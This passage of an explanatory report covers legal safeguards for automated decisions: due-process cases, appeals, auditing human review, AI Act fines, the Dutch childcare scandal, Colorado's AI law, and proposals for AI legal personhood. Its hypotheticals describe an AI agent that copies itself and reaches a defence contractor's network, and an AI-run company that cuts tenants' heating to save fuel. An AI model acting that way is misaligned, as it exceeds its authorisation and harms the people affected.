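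Some of the *Blueprint*'s ideas became instructions to federal agencies. In March 2024 President Biden's budget office told agencies to offer human review and a remedy to people harmed by certain AI-assisted decisions, and to let people opt out where practicable. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the *Blueprint* survives only in the archive of Biden's White House website. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its instructions, dropping the opt-out but still telling agencies to provide timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal when they use AI for high-impact decisions.

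### Stopping a benefit before or after a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process of law, and the courts treat a government benefit someone already receives as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a welfare recipient must have a hearing before payments stop, since losing them might leave the person with nothing to live on.

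George Eldridge received disability benefits, which did not depend on his being poor. In 1972 the authorities reviewed his medical reports and a questionnaire, sent him their reasons, let him reply in writing and then stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, with arrears if he won. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this was enough. It weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

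1. How much the decision affects the person's interests.
2. The risk that the present procedure will produce an error, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce that risk.
3. The government's interests, including the cost and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

On the first factor, the court thought that a disabled worker would usually need the money less urgently than someone on welfare. On the second, it trusted written medical reports more than evidence that depended on a witness's honesty. On the third, it expected hearings before every termination to be expensive, partly because payments would continue in the meantime. The dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and had their furniture repossessed.

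Suppose the invented agency also uses software to stop existing benefits. Each month it cuts off 300 people who were receiving 800 a month, and 30 of these decisions are wrong. A hearing takes two months. If hearings come after payments stop, the 30 people wrongly cut off each go without 1,600 while they wait. If hearings come before, payments continue for anyone who asks for one. If 60 people ask, including 20 of the 30, the agency pays out 96,000 during the wait. Of that, 64,000 goes to people who are not entitled to it, and the agency may never recover much of it.

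The benefit depends on low income, so *Goldberg* would require a hearing before the benefit is stopped. For a benefit like Eldridge's, the second factor would matter more. The Supreme Court accepted a written procedure partly because Eldridge could see the evidence and answer it. A letter that leaves out the software's reasons removes that protection and raises the risk of error. The second factor also covers the value of cheaper safeguards. A ten-minute call to compare the income record with a payslip might prevent most of the 30 errors, and an agency would have trouble justifying a refusal to make it on grounds of cost.

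Houston's school district used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers, who could lose their jobs because of the scores. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. The district later settled.

Maria would have a weaker case in the US because she is a new claimant. The Supreme Court has never held that applicants have the same protection as people who already receive a benefit, although several lower courts have. Due process binds only the government, so it would not help someone a private lender had refused.

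### Appealing outside the agency

If the agency's own reviewer upholds the refusal, Maria needs to be able to appeal to a tribunal or court that is independent of the agency. The appeal should be free or cheap, and she needs enough time to apply and some income while she waits. The tribunal or court should be able to see the decision log and examine how the software works, since a judge who sees only the final letter may assume that the income record is correct.

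An agency can lose such appeals without changing how it decides other people's claims. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the government could not base a Robodebt demand on averaged income, and he reached the same conclusion in other cases that year. The government did not appeal. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were public. Each ruling therefore helped only the person who had complained, and the scheme kept sending demands to others for more than two years.

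An agency should have to publish tribunal decisions about its software, with names removed, and report within a fixed time whether any fault the tribunal found affects other claimants. If a tribunal finds that the software matched Maria by name alone, the agency should search for everyone else the software matched that way.

### Whether appeals are a sufficient safeguard

The right to appeal, which agencies sometimes cite in defence of automated refusals, can go largely unused. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed. Appeals therefore changed about one refusal in ten, and about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged.

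As with nH Predict, the share of appeals that succeed does not measure how many refusals were wrong. Some people won because their doctor sent a missing document, and many of the refusals involved no software. The success rate also evidently depends on who appeals and what they dispute. In insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023 and that insurers upheld 56% of the refusals appealed.

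The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. One side cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among decisions that people had taken to a hearing, and the other cited 3.3% among all decisions to deny or stop benefits. Both figures were accurate, but neither showed how many of the people who never asked for a hearing would have won.

Suppose the clerks at the invented agency catch 60% of the 200 wrong refusals, so that 80 go out each month. If 30% of those 80 people appeal, a high rate compared with the insurance figures, and 80% of them win, appeals will correct about 19 refusals. The other 61 people will still have no money, and 56 would have none even if every appeal succeeded.

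Making it easier to appeal would help. The agency could accept appeals by telephone, put a one-page form in the refusal letter, and tell claimants which document would change the result. Some people would still be too ill, afraid or busy to appeal, and they may be the people who most need the benefit.

Appeals have an advantage over the agency's internal checks because a claimant may know something that is not in the file. Maria knows where she works, which a clerk cannot learn from testing. But the agency cannot assume that people who do not appeal agree with the decision, so it should keep randomly checking confirmed refusals even if few people appeal.

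## Enforcing limits on automated decisions

Few claimants appeal, so someone outside the invented agency has to check whether its clerks really review refusals. An inspector who asks will receive the override instruction. The instruction is sensible, but a written promise of human review can be accurate without being a working control, as an article on the legal site Mondaq points out.

### The three layers of a control

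The same article distinguishes three things that organisations call a "control". The stated control is what a policy or contract requires. The operating mechanism is whatever enforces that requirement, such as software that holds a letter until a clerk has confirmed it. The evidence is the record that the mechanism worked in a particular case.

| Layer | At the agency | What an auditor should request |
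|---|---|---|
| Stated control | The override instruction | Every version of the instruction, the supplier's contract, and what the agency has told claimants and ministers |
| Operating mechanism | The hold on unconfirmed refusals, and reviewers with time to read | Permission settings, a demonstration, the reviewers' screen, rotas, training records and staff targets |
| Evidence | The decision log | The complete log, planted-error results, appeal outcomes, fault reports, and proof that overrides led to payments |

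An organisation can have any of these without the others. If a clerk reads every payslip but records nothing, nobody can verify the check. If two clerks clear 2,000 refusals at 7.2 minutes each, their records will be in order even though most of the review does not happen.

The mechanism takes the most effort to check because checking it usually requires a visit. The auditor could ask the agency to create a refusal for an invented claimant, leave it unconfirmed past the deadline, and see whether the letter goes out. The auditor should also ask what triggers a review, since a control works only on cases the organisation recognises as needing one. If the agency's software also cuts existing payments and labels the cuts "recalculations", those cuts may never reach a reviewer.

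### Sampling the decision log

The agency should not choose which files the auditor reads. The auditor needs the complete log and a count from another source to compare it with. If the log shows 1,880 confirmed refusals in a month, but the company that prints the agency's letters billed it for 1,940 refusal letters, then sixty refusals went out with no recorded review, and no sample from the log would have included them.

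The auditor can then draw a random sample. If a fault affects 5% of files, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty file. If it affects 1%, the auditor needs about 300 files for the same chance. It also makes sense to read files that look odd, such as the fastest reviews, but to count them separately because they would make the fault look more common than it is.

*Very short review times* are the easiest warning sign to spot. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process applied to simple claims and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. If one clerk at the agency confirmed 90 decisions in three hours, that would need an explanation. The clerk may have read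 the files that morning and then confirmed them in a batch, and the list of opened documents would show this.

A very low override rate is suspicious only if the software makes more errors than the clerks correct. If 10% of recommended refusals are wrong and a clerk catches half of the errors, the clerk should override about five refusals in 100. Such a clerk would have only a 0.6% chance of confirming 100 randomly assigned refusals in a row, so a clerk who does this is probably missing most of the errors.

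Identical reasons are normal when many people fail the same income test. They are suspicious when they do not match the file, for example when a reason cites a March tax record and the file contains only April's. Varied reasons are not much reassurance, because a clerk can now have a chatbot write them.

The auditor can use these patterns to decide where to look. To establish what happened, the auditor has to reread the files and talk to the clerks without their managers present.

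### What each enforcer can order

An auditor can report that a review is a sham but usually cannot make anyone fix it. The bodies that can intervene have quite different powers.

| Enforcer | What it can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Inspect, order an organisation to correct data or stop using it, and impose fines | Does not normally grant the benefit, loan or job |
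| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Demand documents, order repairs, withdraw an AI system and impose fines | Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet |
| Labour or consumer agency | In some countries, win compensation or ban a practice | Acts only within its own field |
| Court | Compel evidence, annul a decision, award damages or set aside a law | Somebody has to sue |
| Ombudsman | Examine files and publish recommendations | Usually cannot bind the organisation |
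| Parliamentary inquiry | Question witnesses and publish what it learns | Cannot pay victims or convict anyone |

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can face such fines. The authority might order a correction to the income record of a wrongly refused claimant like Maria, but she would normally need the agency or a tribunal to grant the benefit.

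American agencies have used general laws to obtain some strong remedies. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The same year, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the federal employment discrimination agency that its software automatically rejected older applicants.

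Courts can examine whether a claimed human review was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions. Six months later a lower court found that Uber had still not complied and owed €584,000, at €4,000 for each day of delay. A daily penalty suits this kind of dispute well because the company can stop further charges at any time by providing the explanation.

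### The AI Act's fines and dates

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three maximum fines:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for using AI in a banned way
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most duties of providers and deployers, including the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that the lower figure also applies to somewhat bigger firms, called "small mid-caps", unless the breach involves a banned use. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breached its duties as a deployer would therefore face a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. As under the GDPR, member states decide whether to fine public authorities, so a benefits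 agency may face no fine in some countries.

National authorities enforce most of the Act. The amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. An agency that bought a benefits tool from a supplier would normally still answer to a national authority. The AI Office's officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to cooperate.

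Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. This access is useful because an equality body may notice a pattern of discrimination that a product inspector would miss.

The main dates, as amended, are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
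| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most provisions without a date of their own |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
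| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rule in the last row could delay the invented agency's duties by more than two and a half years. If the agency puts its software into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it has until August 2030 to comply. A private lender's older system may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if its design does not change significantly. This spares organisations from rebuilding working software, but it also gives them a reason not to fix faulty systems.

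### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their entitlement later. From 2013 the tax authority, which ran the benefit, used self-learning software to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International later reported that the staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

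*Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) describes the scandal as risk-scoring algorithms falsely labelling thousands of families as fraudsters. The software did direct suspicion at particular families, but officials' own practices probably caused more of the harm. One team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped their customers' benefits as a group. The authority also interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid a €100 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. A reviewer who overrode the risk score could have spared a parent the investigation, but could not have changed that rule.

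In 2014 the authority stopped payments to around 300 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years trying to get the files. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow her advice. That August the national ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of the families, called it disproportionately harsh and also recommended compensation. The first payments came more than two years later.

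Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, along with members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions and showed that the problem went far beyond Eindhoven. Meanwhile, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents who did everything expected of them, including appealing, could therefore still lose.

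In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned the following month. The data protection authority had reported in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021, more than seven years after the payments in Eindhoven stopped. In April 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people suspected of fraud.

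The two fines total €6.45 million, about 0.4% of what the government has since paid in compensation. They also go to the Dutch treasury, so one part of the state has in effect paid another. The fines put the illegality on record, but journalists, lawyers and politicians had already forced the change.

Another Dutch case was decided faster, less than two years after civil society groups sued. In February 2020, as Kastanas and Pavlidis recount, a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a government system that profiled people for welfare fraud, because it lacked transparency and adequate safeguards. The groups had challenged the system's legal basis, so they did not have to recover money for one family at a time.

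Compensation has taken much longer. More than 69,000 people applied, and the government told the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal) in a letter that it had assessed all of the applications by the end of 2025. More than €1.7 billion had been paid by then, according to answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000 after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. Some cases remain open after assessment because parents are also claiming for further losses. The government aimed to finish the parents' financial compensation by the end of 2027, according to a letter in its official publications (Officiële Bekendmakingen).

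A flat minimum gets money to people without making them prove every loss, but it can pay some of them more than they lost. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, responds to questions about press reports of possible overcompensation. Sandra Palmen, then the junior minister in charge of the recovery, signed the progress report that the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) sent in February. The tax authority had ignored her warning nine years earlier.

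### Colorado and the federal government

In the United States, the dispute is partly over whether states may enforce such limits. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Legal 500. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do it.

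Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its original AI law, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

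Three days later the court approved a pause that Colorado's attorney general had agreed to because legislators were likely to replace the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of Colorado's rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not open a case or investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers the replacement law.

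Companies also cannot be penalised later for violations that occur during the protected period. If the court rules on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could not pursue a lender in April for illegally denying someone a human review in January. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) reports that violations can carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, but that only the attorney general can enforce the law and individuals cannot sue under it. For now, therefore, nobody can penalise a company under the law.

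The replacement law, signed in May, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which removes much of what the Justice Department mainly objected to. The conflict may continue on other grounds. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* reports that a proposed FTC policy statement suggests federal law might override even the narrower version. It also stresses that the court paused enforcement without ruling on the merits.

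Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, a company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence, which makes the exception harder to abuse. If the 28 days run from 19 November, xAI must file by 17 December, but the deadline could be later because the rules become final only 20 days after publication. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI might not file. The order does not specify what happens then, so the attorney general would probably have to ask the court to lift the order.

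xAI has lost similar requests elsewhere. In March a court refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Another court twice refused to block a Minnesota ban on AI "nudification", as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports. Those laws raise different legal questions, so they are only weak evidence of what will happen in Colorado.

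### Whether strict penalties help

The argument for strict penalties is that real reviews are expensive, so a company can save money by skipping them unless the expected fine is larger. Suppose a lender would have to spend €240,000 a year on reviewers, and a regulator has a 10% chance each year of noticing that it doesn't. The fine would have to exceed €2.4 million before skipping the reviews became the more expensive choice. If inspections raised the chance to 50%, a fine of just over €480,000 would be enough. A regulator that can't afford frequent inspections therefore needs larger fines.

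Critics reply that organisations respond to penalties by producing whatever inspectors check. If auditors flag short review times, clerks will leave files open while they do something else, and if auditors flag short reasons, managers will demand longer ones. Five extra minutes of form-filling on each of the agency's 2,000 refusals would take 167 hours a month, a third of the time it has budgeted for reviewing them. Fear of a penalty can also lead clerks to choose the decision that is easiest to justify on paper.

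Businesses also object to penalties whose scope they can't predict. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Colorado's attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. The Chamber wants at least a year to comply or, failing that, a written enforcement policy and a chance to fix problems before being penalized. A written policy seems reasonable, but an automatic chance to fix problems is riskier because a company could put off reviewing refusals properly until it was caught.

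The paperwork objection is much weaker against rules that penalise poor results than against rules that penalise missing documents. Writing longer reasons won't improve a company's catch rate in a test run by outsiders. But under strict penalties for poor results, a company that tests its own reviewers may produce evidence against itself. Colorado's original law gave a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that the replacement dropped it. Without that defence, companies have less incentive to look for their own violations.

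A better arrangement would reduce the penalty for an error that an organisation finds, reports and repairs, and increase it for one that it hides. The AI Act partly does the opposite, because its maximum fine for misleading the authorities is lower than its maximum for breaching the duties. A company with no real review might therefore risk fabricating the records, although an authority could presumably fine it for both the missing review and the false records.

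The size of a fine matters less for public bodies, because taxpayers bear the cost. A fine would put less pressure on the hypothetical agency than an order to stop using the software, reopen every affected refusal by a fixed date and pay claimants what they are owed.

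## Deciding whether an AI system can be a legal person

The orders, fines and payments described so far all fall on people or organisations. Some lawyers and governments want to make the AI system itself a legal person that can hold money and be liable for harm in its own name. Air Canada in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal person, with no law to support this, and lost.

The law can give an AI system some of the rights and duties of a person without giving it all of them. A child can own a house but usually cannot sell it without an adult. A company can own property and go to court but cannot marry. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person since 2017, and two human guardians act for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities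 that societies grant for various reasons, especially practical ones, and argues that lawmakers can grant them separately. The legal scholar Bayern (2016) likewise argues that powers in private law, such as making contracts, do not logically entail constitutional protections or a right to marry.

A legislator can therefore ask what problem each power would solve, and whether something simpler would solve it too.

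| Power | Problem it might solve | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | A user wants to give an agent a budget without risking the rest of their money | A separate account or an ordinary company |
| Making contracts | A supplier wants to know that an agent's order binds somebody | Treat the order as the user's |
| Suing | An agent's customer does not pay | The user sues |
| Facing lawsuits | A victim cannot tell who was behind an agent | A register that links each agent to a person |
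| Paying damages | Nobody was careless, or the person responsible has no money | Compulsory insurance |

Contract law already has an alternative to legal personhood. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract that binds its user even if no human looked at the terms. The case for something new is stronger in the last two rows of the table, where the main proposals concentrate. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

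### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, quotes the drafting committee's suggestion that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The concern was that a robot that learns from experience might cause harm that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen, so a victim could not show that anyone had been careless.

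More than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots in 2018. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that neither existing model of personhood fitted. A status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, and one modelled on companies would still need human beings to represent and direct the robot. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, objected that manufacturers would take less care if the robot were liable.

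A robot has no money to compensate a victim unless somebody gives it some. The law could make a manufacturer put €50,000 into each robot's account for a victim to claim, but it could just as well make the manufacturer insure the robot for that sum, and the European Parliament's own list of options included compulsory insurance. Making the robot an "electronic person" would add something to these options only if it also stopped the victim from claiming against the manufacturer, which critics feared. The European Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU extended manufacturers' liability to software instead.

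### The Algorithmic Corporation

AI agents have since made the problem in the fourth row of the table, finding someone to sue, more serious. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

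Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means linking each action to a human who might be responsible. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the agent that made the harmful choice. They consider thin identity insufficient because even a careful owner may be unable to predict or monitor what an agent does. They point out that if a shop assistant commits a murder, the law punishes the assistant rather than pursuing only the shop.

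Their solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would work like this:

1. A human registers the A-corp. The owner's identity is public, and a sale of the company takes effect only once the register shows it.
2. The A-corp gets a unique number and a secret digital key. The register holds a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the A-corp's signature.
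3. The owner gives the secret key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One may only inspect network settings, and another may spend up to $100.
5. When an agent tries to buy something, the seller's software checks the signature and the permission, which takes a fraction of a second. A purchase outside the permission fails.
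6. Any properly signed action belongs to the A-corp, which cannot plead that a subordinate agent exceeded its instructions.
7. A victim sues the A-corp, follows the register to its owner, and can ask a court to make the owner pay as well if, for example, the owner gave the company too little money or used it to hide a fraud.

These steps deal with thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the fact that an agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything. Suppose an AI manager is trying to book a flight to Istanbul, and another agent that wants to book one to Copenhagen asks for access to the account. The manager has good reason to let it compare taxi prices and nothing more. If the manager shares its key carelessly, other agents will spend the money on their own goals, and its A-corp will go bankrupt. They argue that, over time, only A-corps whose agents pursue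 a consistent set of goals will survive, and that these companies will avoid breaking the law because damages would use up money they need.

The first half of this design is more convincing than the second, because web browsers already use the same kind of digital certificate to verify sites billions of times a day. But it hardly requires a new legal person, since a register could link signed actions directly to a human owner, who is already a legal person.

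The second half is a prediction about how AI agents will behave, and it assumes they will expect to need money later. An agent with one task to finish tonight has little reason to protect the company's balance. Selection also works through failure, and strangers would bear some of the losses from each failed A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fall short and discuss legal mandates, which the government could enforce by controlling access to American markets and computing power.

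### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is considering a simpler version. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose daily affairs an AI agent manages. At the agent's direction the AIC could own property, take on debts and go to court. The main conditions are:

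- *A single member.* One person or organisation owns the AIC and must keep it adequately funded. The member does not have to pay the AIC's debts, unless the member fails to fund it or uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law.
- *Admission.* A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of Delaware's supreme court decides which AICs may operate, and each must meet capital requirements.
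- *An activity log.* The AIC must record what it does.
- *Disclosure.* Customers and suppliers must receive a warning that the AIC is part of a trial and does not have the state's backing, along with the trial's end date and a way to complain.
- *Suspension.* Officials can suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it.
- *A time limit.* The programme ends after 30 months. AICs may not engage in banking.

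The local news site Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators are not expected to consider the bill until 2027, and that an applicant could ask the committee for an exemption from any Delaware regulation, statute or licensing requirement. In principle, that might include the state's new rule against AI agents holding a nursing licence. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the lawyer who drafted the proposal conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try.

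John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says, and that without an accountable legal form the activity will move offshore. The argument for a short, supervised trial is reasonable, because nobody has good evidence yet on how such companies behave. But the supervision depends on who does it, and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that both Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are involved in the scheme. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, would run it and sit on the admissions committee. Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework.

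Delaware also has money at stake. Company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state. A committee whose state earns fees from every AIC is poorly placed to judge whether the trial has failed, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. An outside evaluator with access to the activity logs would be a cheap improvement.

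### Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

Suppose an AI-run company has $100,000 of capital and manages heating systems for landlords. During a cold spell it switches off the boilers in a block of 40 flats to save fuel. The pipes burst and do $25,000 of damage in each flat, or $1 million in total. For the table, suppose also that the company still has all its capital and that its owner is rich enough to pay.

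| Rule | Company pays | Owner pays | Insurer pays | Residents lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, and the shield holds | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Limited liability, but the shield fails | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The AI is not a person and cannot run a company | No such company | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Limited liability with compulsory insurance | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $0 |

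In the first row, each household gets $2,500 towards $25,000 of damage. This would be the normal result for an AIC, and also for an A-corp, since Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability by default. The residents could try to reach the second row by arguing that the owner had underfunded the company. In Delaware they might struggle, because the owner could reply that the state's committee had approved the $100,000. Even a successful claim might lead only to another company with no money, because the AIC's single member can be an organisation. The A-corp is stricter because its owners must be identifiable humans.

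An ordinary company with $100,000 and a human manager would also leave the same $900,000 unpaid because of limited liability. But the residents could sue a manager who carelessly turned off the boilers, since the law usually holds people liable for their own careless acts even when they act for a company. If an AI agent turned off the boilers, there would be no manager to sue, and the residents would have to show that the owner or the software's developer was at fault.

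The shield also affects how much care the company takes. Suppose this accident had a 10% chance of happening, and a $50,000 temperature sensor would have prevented it. The expected damage was $100,000, so the sensor was worth buying. But a company that can lose only $100,000 has an expected loss of $10,000, so it will do better without the sensor. Buying one would make financial sense only if the company had more than $500,000 at risk. This is a problem for the theory of thick identity, because an AI manager that responds perfectly to incentives would skip the sensor.

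Compulsory insurance deals with this fairly well. An insurer covering the other $900,000 would have to charge at least $90,000 a year without the sensor and far less with it, so the company would buy the sensor. Insurers might refuse to cover some AI-run companies at any affordable price. That would inconvenience their owners, but the state would learn something about the risk before residents were harmed.

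Arbel and colleagues say they would start with limited liability for owners, but would accept wider or even unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. It would be safer for the public if the law began with full insurance or full liability, and relaxed the requirement for the kinds of business that turn out to cause little harm.

### Companies with no human owner

Argentina's government wants to go further than either American design. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to create the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could own and operate, with or without human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody would be left to hold accountable, since the threat of prison does not deter a machine, and that legal personhood would give AI agents broad access to the financial and political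 system. Milei replied that personhood makes AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine such a company, seize its assets or dissolve it.

Those powers work against a company that has assets and wants to keep its registration, but they are much less effective against an AI agent that can open another company the next day. A non-human corporation also lacks the one feature that makes the A-corp useful to a victim, which is a human shareholder whom a court can pursue once the money is gone.

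*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argued for banning algorithms from running businesses. As Arbel and colleagues summarise the argument, companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime and would register wherever the rules were weakest. Argentina's offer of a new legal form, low corporate tax and no AI regulation gives some support to the concern about registration. But one country's ban would not stop these companies from registering in another.

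Other critics see the analogy with companies as a reason for caution. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights resemble corporate rights more than human rights, and that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. On this view, talk of rights for machines could protect their manufacturers from liability.

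AI companies already try to use rights in this way. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense in a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old. These cases suggest that a company facing a large claim will use whatever rights are available. However, both companies relied on human or corporate rights, so the cases do not show what an AI legal person would do.

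### "The Rights Monster"

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument against AI personhood. It rejects both routes to legal personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

On the first route, an AI system would become a natural person because it deserved to. Hoel and Aguirre think this requires a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and includes good and bad feelings, since natural personhood protects whoever has those experiences. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, given their design. Even a conscious one, they say, would lack the right kind of consciousness, because it works more like a swarm than an individual. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and copies appear and vanish. Arbel and colleagues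 find AI agents hard to count for the same reasons.

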